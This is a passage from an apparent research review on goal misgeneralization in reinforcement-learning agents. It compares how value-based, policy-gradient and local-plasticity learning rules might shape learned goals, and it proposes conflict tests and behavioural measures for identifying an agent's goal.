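The closest existing evidence comes from a single kind of agent. PPO trains its actor and critic on the same experience and reward, so Langosco and colleagues could compare what each had learned in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end wall during training. They recorded the critic's estimate of future reward for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most affected the estimate and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin, although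 they allow that the coin may have had some influence.

In the test with the permeable end wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

Differences in experience cannot explain this mismatch, and differences in visual processing can explain little of it, because the actor and critic shared the convolutional network that processes the image and had separate layers only on top of it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. The counts are of images and wall crossings, not separately trained agents, so they can't be used to estimate how much the mismatch varies between seeds.

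Given this mismatch, a value-based agent that acted on this critic's estimates should stay at the permeable wall. It would pick the move with the highest r + γV(s′), and because there is no reward at the wall, only the estimates matter. If the critic gave 9 to a position beside the wall and 6 to a position beyond it, then with the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, staying would be worth 8.99 and going through 5.99. The agent would also stay for any other estimates that peak at the wall. The same reward would then have produced one agent that runs right and another that seeks the wall.

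There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. The critic never chose actions in training, so errors in its estimates never affected where the agent went. It learned to evaluate the situations that a right-running actor reached, and no training level had anything beyond the wall. An agent that acted on the estimates would have had different experiences and might have corrected some of the errors.

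A Q-network estimates a value for each action. In training, the agent reached the coin by moving right, so a Q-network should have learned a high value for moving right beside the wall. It might therefore run straight through the permeable wall, as the actor did, even if its estimates were also highest beside the wall.

How reliably a Q-network would choose the better move depends on the discount. One square from the coin, going right is worth 10. Going left delays the coin by two moves, so with a discount of 0.999 it is worth 0.999² × 10, or 9.98. A Q-network has to get this difference of 0.02 right, while an actor only has to make one move more likely than the other. With a discount of 0.9, the difference would be 1.9. An experimenter who copied the published PPO settings could therefore get an incompetent value-based agent, or one whose choices at the wall were little better than chance.

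The discount factor also casts doubt on the idea that the critic assigned value to the wall itself. A coin 100 moves away is still worth 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 9, so distance alone explains little of the rise in the estimates. Much of the rise probably reflects the risk of dying on the way, which has passed once the agent reaches the wall. If so, the estimates were higher at the wall because reaching it meant the agent was nearly certain to succeed.

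Two experiments would separate these possibilities. One would let a trained PPO critic choose moves by trying each one in a copy of the game and comparing the critic's value estimates for the resulting states. The other would train a Q-network from scratch. If the agent controlled by the critic stayed at the wall but the Q-network agent ran through it, the CoinRun mismatch would be weak evidence about value-based agents in general.

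### How far an update spreads

Even a competent Q-network might generalize differently from a policy network, which matters because a conflict test always presents something new. Suppose a network computes an object's value by adding a weight for yellow and a weight for being a line, both starting at 0. The agent reaches a yellow line, earns a reward of 10, and raises each weight by 1. The value of a yellow line rises by 2, and the values of a yellow gem and a red line each rise by 1, although the agent has never encountered either. A lookup table with a separate entry for every object would change only the entry for yellow lines. An agent using this table could learn to reach yellow lines perfectly and still have no preference between the gem and the red line.

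Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured this kind of spread, which they call *interference*. For a network with output f, the interference between situations u and v is

ρ(u, v) = ∇f(u) · ∇f(v)

where each gradient lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) for the yellow line and (1, 0) for the gem, so the interference between them is 1. In a lookup table it is 0.

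The researchers trained agents to identify pictures they could see only in part. An agent began with a window of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the picture. At each step it could move the window or name one of ten classes, and the episode ended with a correct answer or after 20 steps. Some agents learned with a Double Q-learning version of DQN and others with REINFORCE. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers with the same architectures. They compared interference with the *generalization gap*, the difference between performance on training pictures and on new ones.

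Given enough training pictures, value-based agents with less interference had larger gaps, which is expected if low interference means memorising. The relationship was reversed among the classifiers. For REINFORCE, the correlations between interference and gap at each training set size were mostly below 0.3 in magnitude, though one was −0.60. The experiment suggests that value-based agents memorise in a distinctive way, but it doesn't establish that policy-gradient agents generalise better.

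Results from three Atari games suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one moment of play, then measured how its prediction error changed at moments up to 30 steps before and after. When the network learned fixed targets from a trained agent, errors at neighbouring moments tended to fall too. Under Q-learning this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers it was slightly negative. In a further test on recorded play, gradients at neighbouring moments became more alike as λ approached 1 and the targets relied less on bootstrapping. These findings support changing λ gradually, as proposed above, and using the same optimiser in every arm.

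Their explanation is that bootstrapped targets can move the estimates for neighbouring states in opposite directions. For example, in a row of six states with no rewards and no discounting, each state's target is the estimate for the next state. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, every estimate with a successor should rise by 1, so an update that spreads to neighbouring states improves their estimates too. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in direction. An update that spreads is then wrong about half the time, and the network does better if it represents the states separately.

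Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add a mathematical reason. They split the error in an agent's value estimates into parts, according to how each part changes from one move to the next. Under temporal-difference learning with a lookup table, the share of a part that remains after an amount of training t is

e^(−(1 − γm)t)

where m is 1 for a part that is the same in every state and −1 for a part that changes sign with every move. Imagine an agent that shuttles between two squares, with γ at 0.9. The average of the two values has m = 1 and the difference between them has m = −1. At t = 1, 90% of the error in the average remains, but only 15% of the error in the difference. An agent that learns from whole-episode returns has 37% of each left. Temporal-difference learning thus picks up the contrasts between neighbouring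 states long before it picks up what they have in common, and a network that starts by fitting contrasts learns to treat neighbours separately.

To check this in real agents, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one move at a time and recorded how each update changed its outputs in many states. They arranged the results in a matrix with one row per update. The *rank* of this matrix is roughly the number of independent patterns among its rows. An update to a lookup table changes the output for only one state, so the rank is as high as possible. If a network had a single weight, every update would change the outputs in the same pattern and the rank would be 1. DQN agents started with a low rank. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose until the agents' updates resembled those of a lookup table, but it stayed low for agents that received no reward.

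They also compared actors with critics on the Procgen games, using ten training levels and four seeds. The agents learned with PPO, in which the actor and critic share a network, or with DAAC, which uses separate networks. DAAC's critic, which learns only from temporal-difference errors, had the highest rank early in training in every game, but the actors overtook it later in some games. At least part of the difference is therefore temporary, and testing agents only early in training could exaggerate it.

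These measurements describe how far credit spreads, but not whether it spreads to the gem or to the red line. They most directly predict that value-based agents will fail conflict tests more often, by wandering or choosing at random, rather than that they will favour colour or shape. If 30 of 100 Q-learning agents lost their competence in the test and only 5 of 100 PPO agents did, comparing only the competent agents would exclude many more Q-learning agents, and those excluded might not be typical of Q-learning agents as a whole.

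Lyle and colleagues tested a remedy, *distillation*, that could serve as a further arm of the experiment. They trained new networks to imitate finished PPO agents. On new levels the copies did clearly better than the originals in five games, which the researchers attribute partly to the absence of temporal-difference updates. A copy learns its teacher's behaviour without repeating its teacher's history of updates. If a Q-learning agent went to the red line and most of its copies went to the yellow gem, the agent's goal would have depended on that history, because imitating its behaviour in training would not have been enough to reproduce the goal.

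### Scores on new levels

Newer value-based agents are strong enough for a fair comparison. In the experiments by Gallici and colleagues, PQN beat PPO on ten Atari games and trained in 1 hour, while PPO took 2.5. On Craftax, a survival game with many tasks, PQN scored 16% and PPO 15.3%. Most of their results are averages over ten seeds, but the Atari results use only three. PQN fell short of human scores mainly in games where reward is hard to find. Gallici and colleagues attribute this to its simple random exploration, a weakness that would not show up in a small maze.

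Researchers have also trained both families on Procgen under nearly the same conditions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains value-based agents on the first 200 levels of each game at the easy setting and tests them on unseen levels. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 200 easy levels. It trains PPO, and versions of PPO that give the actor or the critic an extra objective, for 25 million steps. It notes that PPO scores differ significantly between training and test levels in every game.

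An agent's score on unseen levels does not reveal which goal it learned. In the ordinary version of CoinRun, new levels still have the coin at the end, so an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right both collect it. If PQN scored higher than PPO on these levels, that would show that PQN handles obstacles better, but not whether it was seeking the coin or just running right.

Moving the coin or the cheese reveals an agent's goal only if the experimenter also scores the proxy. Suppose two agents each find the cheese in 20% of mazes, but one reaches the corner in 90% and the other in 25%. Only the agent that usually reaches the corner has a clear goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the proxy by giving each trained mouse a point the first time it reached the corner, a reward they never used in training. The agents that did badly at finding cheese scored well on this measure, so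 they had kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy.

None of these studies gave agents from different families a conflict test. In May 2026 Brown and Young, who trained only PPO agents, still listed action-value methods such as DQN as important future work. But one of their findings suggests a test on which the families should differ. They trained agents to reach one object and then another. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. This resembles the blocking effect Kamin found in rats.

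An invented example shows why the effect might depend on the algorithm. After earning 10 for reaching red crosses, an agent values red at 5 and crosses at 5. The reward then moves to red diamonds. A value-based agent predicts 5 for a red diamond but receives 10, so it corrects its estimates until red is at 7.5 and diamonds are at 2.5. A policy-gradient agent has no prediction to correct, and its updates shrink as the chosen action becomes certain. If its attraction to red already takes it to the diamond 99% of the time, its updates are close to zero and it learns almost nothing about diamonds. If the agents must then choose between a blue diamond and a blue ring, the value-based agent should choose the diamond, while the policy-gradient agent should have hardly any preference. This difference might not appear if the Q-network behaves like a lookup table, since it could then raise its estimate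 for red diamonds without learning anything about diamonds of other colours.

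## Comparing local and global plasticity rules

Value-based and actor-critic agents with neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. An experimenter can keep the algorithm family, the reward and the prediction error the same and change only how the error reaches the network's connections. A *plasticity rule* is the formula that converts the error into changes in the connections. A *global rule*, such as backpropagation, uses each connection's exact effect on the error. A *local rule* uses only signals available at the connection, sometimes with a reward signal broadcast to the whole network. Neuroscientists study local rules because a synapse, the brain's version of a connection, has no obvious way to get the information that backpropagation needs.

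### Delivering the same error in different ways

Suppose a network has inputs xⱼ, a layer of hidden units with activities hᵢ, and one output V, the estimate of future reward:

hᵢ = f(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

V = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the connection from input j to hidden unit i, wᵢ is the connection from that unit to the output, and f is a fixed function. As before, δ is the critic's prediction error (the temporal-difference error). Every rule below changes the output connections by αδhᵢ, where α is the learning rate. The rules differ only in what they do to the hidden layer.

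| Rule | Change in Aᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | αδ wᵢ fᵢ′ xⱼ |
| Feedback alignment | αδ cᵢ fᵢ′ xⱼ |
| Broadcast signal | αδ fᵢ′ xⱼ |

The factor fᵢ′ measures how strongly unit i responds to a small change in its input. Both fᵢ′ and xⱼ are available at the connection, and a chemical such as dopamine could carry δ to every unit. But wᵢ is the strength of a later connection, and neuroscientists know of no simple mechanism that would carry its value back to this one.

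*Feedback alignment* replaces each wᵢ with a random number cᵢ that stays fixed during training. This works because the output connections come to resemble the random numbers. When δ is positive, the rule raises the activity of units with a positive cᵢ and lowers that of units with a negative cᵢ. The output rule then raises wᵢ most for the most active units, so a unit with a high cᵢ tends to acquire a high wᵢ. A broadcast signal is the special case in which every cᵢ is the same.

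An invented example shows how these rules could produce different goals. One hidden unit responds only to colour and another only to shape, and f leaves its input unchanged, so fᵢ′ is 1. Both input connections start at 1, and the output connections start at 3 for colour and 2 for shape, so the agent values a yellow line at 5. Reaching the line earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the error is 5. The table shows the first update with a learning rate of 0.01, and the values the agent would reach by training in very small steps until the error was zero.

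| Rule | First change in the colour and shape inputs | Final value of colour alone and shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.15, 0.10 | 6.3, 3.7 |
| Feedback alignment, with feedback of 1 and 3 | 0.05, 0.15 | 4.7, 5.3 |
| Broadcast signal | 0.05, 0.05 | 5.8, 4.2 |

All three agents learn to value a yellow line at exactly 10. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, the feedback-alignment agent goes to the line and the other two go to the gem. Colour initially counts 1.5 times as much as shape. Backpropagation raises this ratio to 1.7 because it makes larger changes to units with larger output connections, while the broadcast signal lowers it to 1.4.

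With feedback of 3 and 1 instead, the same agent would value colour at 6.9 and shape at 3.1, so the example does not show that feedback alignment favours shape. Random feedback may instead make preferences vary more between runs without changing their average. An experimenter who compared only the share of agents choosing the gem would miss this effect, but could detect it by training several agents with the same initial weights and levels but different feedback.

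### The angle between an update and the gradient

Let g be the list of changes that backpropagation would make to a layer and ĝ the list that a local rule makes. The angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = (g · ĝ) / (|g| |ĝ|)

An angle of 0° means the two updates point the same way. At 90° a small local update does not reduce the error, and beyond 90° it increases it. In the example, g is proportional to (3, 2), and the angle is 38° for feedback alignment and 11° for the broadcast signal.

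To measure the angle in a real agent, an experimenter calculates both updates from the same weights and the same batch of experience, then applies only the local one. The gradient here is the one backpropagation would follow with the temporal-difference target held fixed. The experimenter has to measure each layer separately, because including the output connections, which change identically under every rule, would reduce the 38° to 35° and make the local rule look closer to the gradient than it is.

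Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond accuracy*, split a local update into two parts:

ĝ = ρg + e, where ρ = (ĝ · g) / (g · g)

The number ρ is the length of the step's component along the gradient, relative to the length of backpropagation's step, and e is the remainder, perpendicular to the gradient. In the example, ρ is 0.69 for feedback alignment and 0.38 for the broadcast signal, even though the broadcast signal has the smaller angle. Doubling all the feedback would double ρ and leave the angle unchanged, so an experimenter should report both.

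The remainder e matters most for learned goals. For small steps it has no effect on the error, so it does not change the value of a yellow line. But in the example it lowers the colour connection and raises the shape connection, in proportions that cancel as long as colour and shape occur together. The training reward cannot correct this shift, but a conflict test would reveal it. Two rules can therefore produce different goals even when the angle between their updates is small, because slight shifts in the same direction can add up over thousands of updates.

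### Credit over time

An agent that has to remember something needs a *recurrent* network, in which hidden units also send signals to one another. This creates a second problem for training the hidden layer, because a connection that was active some time ago may have contributed to a current error. Temporal-difference learning passes value back from one situation to the preceding one, but it doesn't determine which past activity inside the network should receive credit.

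Suppose each hidden unit keeps a fraction κ of its internal state from one step to the next:

vᵢ(t) = κvᵢ(t−1) + Σₖ Aᵢₖ hₖ(t−1) + input

with hᵢ = f(vᵢ), where Aᵢₖ now connects hidden unit k to hidden unit i. The standard global rule is *backpropagation through time*. It records a whole stretch of activity and works backwards, calculating a credit Gᵢ(t) for each unit at each step:

Gᵢ(t) = fᵢ′(t) Lᵢ(t) + κGᵢ(t+1) + fᵢ′(t) Σₘ Aₘᵢ Gₘ(t+1)

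ΔAᵢₖ = α Σₜ Gᵢ(t) hₖ(t−1)

The first term of Gᵢ(t), the learning signal Lᵢ(t) = δ(t)wᵢ, is the unit's direct effect on the current estimate. The middle term is its effect through its own later state, and the last term is its effect through other units. Because Gᵢ(t) depends on Gᵢ(t+1), it can't be calculated until the later time steps have occurred.

*Eligibility propagation*, or *e-prop*, drops the last term. What remains can run forwards, with each connection keeping a fading memory of its own activity, the *eligibility trace*:

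εᵢₖ(t) = κεᵢₖ(t−1) + hₖ(t−1)

ΔAᵢₖ = α Σₜ Lᵢ(t) fᵢ′(t) εᵢₖ(t)

With κ at 0.8, 0.8³, or 51%, of a signal's original trace remains three steps later, when the reward arrives, compared with 12.5% when κ is 0.5. *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019), an early paper on e-prop, reports that the rule came close to backpropagation through time on a speech-recognition benchmark.

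The missing term could influence what an agent learns to value. Suppose a cue activates unit 1, unit 1 activates unit 2 a moment later, and only unit 2 connects to the output. Backpropagation through time credits the connection from the cue to unit 1. E-prop gives that connection no credit, because unit 1 has no direct effect on the output (w₁ is 0) and e-prop omits its effect through unit 2. If a second cue reaches unit 2 directly and predicts the same reward, e-prop will credit only the second cue. This suggests that, among cues that predict reward equally well, e-prop agents should rely more than the other agents on cues that a single unit can store, which an experiment could test.

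### Changing one kind of credit at a time

Many studies of local rules treat credit assignment over time and credit assignment across the network as separate problems. *Traces Propagation* (2025), for instance, lists eligibility traces as a remedy for the first and feedback alignment as a remedy for the second. An experimenter can therefore vary the two remedies independently, training four groups of agents with the same recurrent network, exploration and temporal-difference error.

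| Learning signal | Credit through other units' later activity | Only the unit's own memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, δwᵢ | Backpropagation through time | E-prop with exact feedback |
| Random, δcᵢ | Backpropagation through time with random output feedback | E-prop with random feedback |

Moving down a column changes only how the error enters the hidden layer, and moving along a row changes only how the network assigns credit to past activity. If the groups in the top row chose the yellow gem in 70% and 68% of tests, and those in the bottom row in 50% and 48%, the feedback would account for a difference of 20 points and the missing term for 2. If the four figures were instead 70%, 69%, 68% and 45%, neither change would matter much alone, and a study that compared only the first group with the last would wrongly suggest that one of the changes had a large effect by itself.

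The separation between credit over time and credit across the network is not perfect, because the term that e-prop drops carries credit back in time through other units. Another arm could keep the term and replace the weights Aₘᵢ in it with fixed random numbers. *Neko* (2021), a software library that separates the network from the learning rule, includes e-prop with both exact and random feedback, which would make it easier to hold everything else constant.

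The task has to require memory, or the columns of the table will not differ usefully. In the 5 by 5 maze with the yellow line, the agent can see everything it needs. A suitable variant would show the line for one step, hide it, and make the agent walk to it from memory. The conflict test would briefly show a red line and a yellow gem in different places. Some memory tasks, however, need no learning inside the recurrent network. Prince, Eyono and colleagues (2021) point out in *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network with fixed random connections and a trained output layer can solve several associative tasks. A fifth arm using such a network would show whether the hidden layer had to learn anything.

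### Random feedback with temporal-difference errors

The study closest to this design is *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, published in eLife. It trained networks of 5 to 40 recurrent units to predict reward, using one temporal-difference error for all connections. It compared exact feedback, fixed random feedback, and a network in which only the output connections learned. The first two took account only of activity one step earlier, so neither used eligibility traces or full backpropagation through time. The comparison therefore changes only the learning signal, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

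In the main task, a cue came three steps before a reward of 1, and the next cue came four to seven steps after the reward. The researchers ran 100 simulations of each kind and compared the learned values with the true ones after 1,000 trials. Both trained networks did better than the untrained one at every size. Exact feedback did somewhat better with 10 units or fewer, and random feedback with 25 or more. With seven units, fewer random-feedback runs succeeded, but those that did reached values similar to the others.

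The researchers also tracked the angle between the output connections and the random feedback. For linear units, this equals the angle between the two hidden-layer updates. With seven units, the angle fell during training, as feedback alignment predicts, and runs with a smaller angle tended to assign a higher value to the moment before the reward. The correlation was only −0.29, so alignment explained about 8% of the variation between runs.

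They then required the unit activities, output connections and feedback to be zero or positive, partly because neurons cannot fire at negative rates. Two lists of such numbers are never more than 90° apart, so the feedback was roughly aligned from the start. It did not align any further, but the networks generally learned more accurately than before. A version that sent identical feedback to every unit did somewhat worse than one with varied random feedback, but still beat the untrained networks. A broadcast signal can therefore be enough when the network predicts a single number.

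One of their tasks comes close to testing learned goals. They added a distractor, a second cue that appeared at random on up to 30% of time steps. Both trained networks still learned the value of the real cue better than untrained ones did. The distractor did not predict reward, so a network that valued it would have been wrong. But with little change to the existing simulation, the second cue could always appear with the first, like the glow and the hum. Presenting each cue alone would then show how each rule divided the value between them.

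### When a weak learner looks like a different one

The same researchers gave their networks an actor as well as a critic and let them choose between two actions. One action brought a reward of 2 after two steps, and the other a reward of 1 after one step. With a discount of 0.8 per step, the larger reward was worth 1.6 times as much as the smaller one. After nearly 3,000 trials, the networks with exact feedback tended to choose the larger reward, as did those with random feedback unless they had few units. The networks with untrained recurrent connections tended to choose the smaller, earlier reward.

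The untrained networks made these choices because they were poor at learning about delayed rewards of any kind, not because they preferred earlier ones. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the networks had become impatient, but every network had the same rewards and discount. In another task, both rewards arrived after two steps, and the untrained networks still showed no strong tendency to choose the larger.

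Local rules are especially prone to this confusion because they often learn one part of a task before another. Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019), in *Using local plasticity rules to train recurrent neural networks*, trained a network whose correct output depended on its inputs four and six steps earlier. Their rule reliably learned the four-step dependency but only partly learned the six-step one. If both inputs had predicted the same reward, a network trained this way might have relied on the more recent one, and that reliance could have looked like a goal.

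A weak learner can also blur a preference that it shares with a stronger one. Suppose that agents in two arms head for the gem in 90% of the levels where they navigate competently, and end up at either object with equal probability when they get lost. If the backpropagation agents never get lost and the local-rule agents get lost in 40% of levels, the second group will reach the gem in

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%

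of levels. The gap of 16 points would come entirely from navigation, so the experimenter has to match the arms on skill before comparing their choices.

### Step size and generalisation

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues trained the same recurrent networks with backpropagation through time and with three local rules, including e-prop with exact feedback and a similar rule with random feedback. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits presented as sequences, generating patterns, and deciding whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. The rules reached mostly comparable accuracy in training, but on new examples accuracy dropped more with the local rules than with backpropagation through time, and the size of the drop varied more from run to run.

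Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ρ, which was between about 0.02 and 0.3 in their experiments. A network that takes short steps along the gradient can settle where the error rises steeply if the weights change slightly. They prove, for a simplified case, that training can settle only where the curvature is below 1/η for backpropagation through time and below 1/(|ρ|η) for a local rule, where η is the learning rate. With ρ at 0.1, the local rule can therefore settle where the curvature is up to ten times as great. Raising its learning rate does not solve the problem, because that also increases e, and the updates soon became unstable in their experiments.

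To test this explanation, they multiplied each update of backpropagation through time by ρ. With these smaller updates, the algorithm reached regions with curvature similar to those the local rule reached, and it generalised less well. Much of the apparent disadvantage of a local rule may therefore come from the size of its steps along the gradient rather than the direction of its updates.

A comparison of learned goals should include the same control. If agents trained with ordinary and shortened backpropagation prefer different objects, step size affects the goal. If agents trained with shortened backpropagation still differ from those trained with the local rule, the remainder e is the likelier cause. Without this control, an experimenter could attribute an effect to the local rule that a lower learning rate would also produce.

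### Larger tasks and newer results

*A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec et al., 2020) extended e-prop to learning from reward. It tested the rule with temporal-difference errors and exact feedback, and in a separate set-up without those errors, with both exact and random feedback. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* notes that the earlier paper did not show results for random feedback combined with temporal-difference errors. The later study tested that combination, but on much simpler tasks than video games.

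In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) tried a different local rule on harder tasks. Each layer of their Q-learning agent, Artificial Dopamine, estimates the value of every action and learns from its own temporal-difference error. No error passes between layers, but each layer sends its activity to the layer below at the next time step. The agent acts on the average of the layers' estimates.

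The researchers tested the algorithm on 14 tasks with 10 seeds each. On five simplified Atari games, it matched DQN on Breakout, did slightly better on Asterix and Freeway, and did worse on Seaquest and Space Invaders. On five simulated robot tasks, it performed nearly as well as two strong algorithms that use backpropagation, but needed slightly more experience. Removing the connections to lower layers severely reduced its scores on Seaquest and Asterix.

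The network also differed from DQN's, so these scores can't show the effect of the error's route alone. An experimenter could study that route's effect on goals by training the same layered network again with errors passing between layers. Because every layer estimates values, a conflict test could also show whether one layer assigns a higher value to the gem while another assigns a higher value to the line, even if the average makes the agent appear to have a clear preference.

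The clearest recent comparison with backpropagation through time comes from *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a network of 512 simulated neurons to control 12 of the robot's leg joints. The neurons communicated by brief pulses, or *spikes*, as real ones do. The network learned by imitating a controller that had itself learned from reward, so it received a detailed error at every step. The researchers measured how much of a ten-second episode passed before the simulated robot fell.

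| Rule for the recurrent connections | Share of the episode completed |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 98.0% |
| E-prop with exact feedback | 100.0% |
| None, with only the output connections trained | 43.7% |
| Spike timing with a broadcast signal | 11.2% |

The figures are averages over three runs. For the recurrent connections, the cosine between the updates of e-prop and backpropagation through time was 0.99, an angle of about 8°. The networks trained by the two rules both kept the robot upright but followed the commanded velocity poorly, with average errors of 0.71 and 0.73 metres per second, against 0.09 for the controller they imitated. This shared pattern of success and failure slightly supports the view that different rules converge. On the real robot, the robot fell within nine seconds in every trial of the e-prop network, and the network trained by backpropagation through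 time performed similarly.

Atwi and colleagues conclude that the deciding factor was whether each neuron received its own feedback, but their comparison does not fully establish this. The broadcast rule also used a different kind of trace, which strengthened or weakened a connection according to which neuron had fired first, and its neurons fired about 15 times as often as those trained with e-prop. An experiment that kept e-prop's trace but replaced its learning signal with a single broadcast number would isolate the effect of the feedback. The number of outputs probably matters too, because a single number can show that a network's reward estimate was too low but not which of 12 joints moved wrongly.

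Local rules have not yet matched backpropagation at the largest scales. A 2026 survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad), finds that the largest networks still depend on backpropagation or methods closely derived from gradients. Deeper networks are particularly difficult for e-prop, which was designed for a single recurrent layer. *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) extends it to assign credit through several layers as well as over time. *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* (Williams, Payeur and Lajoie, 2026) found that, in a simplified linear model, a local rule with random feedback had fewer stable solutions than gradient-based learning and converged more slowly. If that also holds in ordinary networks, the local rule may be unable to teach some goals that backpropagation can.

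The experiments on random feedback, generalisation, layered errors and the robot measured prediction accuracy, reward earned or time before a fall. None included a conflict test. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues tested their networks on new examples, but each example had one correct answer.

### From one local rule to the brain

Even if e-prop agents preferred the gem and backpropagation agents preferred the line, we couldn't conclude that brains, which presumably use local rules, favour colour too. Rules limited to local information can still use it in different ways. In the example with two hidden units, two equally local rules produced opposite preferences because one used feedback of 1 and 3 and the other used 3 and 1. The rule that Marschall and colleagues tested differs even more from e-prop. Their neurons have separate compartments and alternate between two phases, and one set of connections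 learns to predict the network's next activity so that another set can estimate the gradient.

Nobody knows which of these rules, if any, the brain uses. Prince and colleagues, reporting the views of a panel of neuroscientists, suggest that brain regions may differ in their learning strategies and even in their objectives. Researchers cannot yet follow large numbers of synapses in an animal as it learns, so they cannot determine the rule directly from how the synapses change. The experiments described earlier, in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons or removed part of a monkey's cortex, altered the signals or structures involved in learning but did not identify the rule. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) also finds that most proposed rules address credit across the network and few address credit over time.

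*Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) compared trained networks with recordings from real neurons. At equal accuracy, networks trained with e-prop resembled the recordings about as closely as those trained with backpropagation through time. Architecture and initial conditions could affect the resemblance more than the learning rule did. Two rules can therefore fit the same recordings and still divide value differently between colour and shape. The recordings would not show this difference unless the animal had faced a conflict test.

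A stronger inference would need several unrelated local rules to shift the preference in the same direction, each compared with backpropagation on the same network. The shift would also have to persist across different architectures and initial weights. Even then, the result would only be a prediction about animals, which researchers could test by rewarding an animal for approaching an object and then offering it the object's colour and shape separately.

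## Measuring which goal an agent has learned

A conflict test, which offers an object's colour and shape separately, reveals a goal only if the agent chooses between them. An agent may also reach a yellow gem because it is lost, tends to turn left or is closer to that gem. An experimenter can rule out these explanations by first measuring the agent's skill on ordinary levels it has not seen, then running conflict tests, then changing one feature of those tests at a time, and finally examining the network. The later steps take more work and are harder to interpret, and they are wasted on an agent that cannot find its way.

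The main measure has to come from behaviour, because some agents, such as those trained with REINFORCE, have no critic whose value estimates can be inspected. And even when there is a critic, its estimates may not match the actor's choices, as happened in CoinRun.

### Counting what the agent reaches

In the maze with the yellow line, the skill check uses new levels that contain only a yellow line. Skill could be measured as the share of levels in which the agent reaches the line within, say, 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used this limit to cut off runs in which a language model moving through text versions of grid mazes only went back and forth.

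A conflict test with a red line and a yellow gem has three outcomes, since the agent may reach neither object. Suppose agent A reaches the gem in 60 levels, the line in 20 and neither in 20, while agent B reaches the gem in 45, the line in 15 and neither in 40. Each agent took the gem in 75% of the levels where it reached an object, so they differ only in skill. Counting gems alone would make B look less attracted to them. Brown and Young therefore recorded "neither" as a separate outcome. The counts also need the earlier correction for accidental contact.

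With more than two objects, an experimenter can also check whether an agent's choices are orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If a yellow gem scores 2, a red line 1 and a blue ring 0, the agent should take the gem over the line 73% of the time and the gem over the ring 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers the gem to the line, the line to the ring and the ring to the gem. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used those scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training did not require the agent to choose consistently between objects. The method needs only a record of choices, so it works for every family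 of algorithms.

### Random moves during the test

Value-based agents usually make random moves in training, and an experimenter who leaves these on during testing will underestimate how strong the agents' preferences are. At a fork with two exits, an agent that always prefers the gem will take the wrong exit 5% of the time with an exploration rate of 0.1, and 25% of the time with a rate of 0.5. In a small maze, one random step can also land on an object and end the episode. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues raised the exploration rate of an otherwise optimal agent from 0.1 to 0.9, and their measure of how strongly it pursued its goal fell towards zero.

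Switching off exploration for the Q-learning agents creates a different problem if the PPO agents still sample their actions from their policies. Q-learning agents that always take their top-ranked action would choose the gem in every level even if they preferred it only slightly, which would make a mild preference look complete. PPO agents with the same preference would sometimes choose something else.

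Testing every agent in two ways would help show whether a difference between the arms comes from how the agents pick moves. In the first test, all agents take their top-ranked action. In the second, they all draw actions at random in proportion to their preferences, with the temperature of the Q-learning agents set so that both arms move equally randomly on ordinary levels. A difference that appears in both tests probably has another cause. The first test needs many different mazes because an agent that never acts randomly repeats the same path in the same maze, so a hundred episodes there amount to a single observation.

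### Agents and devices

An agent that reaches the gem often might still be following a simple rule, such as keeping a wall on its left. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to weigh the two explanations. They call a system an *agent* to the extent that a goal explains its actions, and a *device* to the extent that a fixed rule from inputs to actions explains them. Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Its likelihood under each explanation is

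p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the candidate goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the candidate rules d

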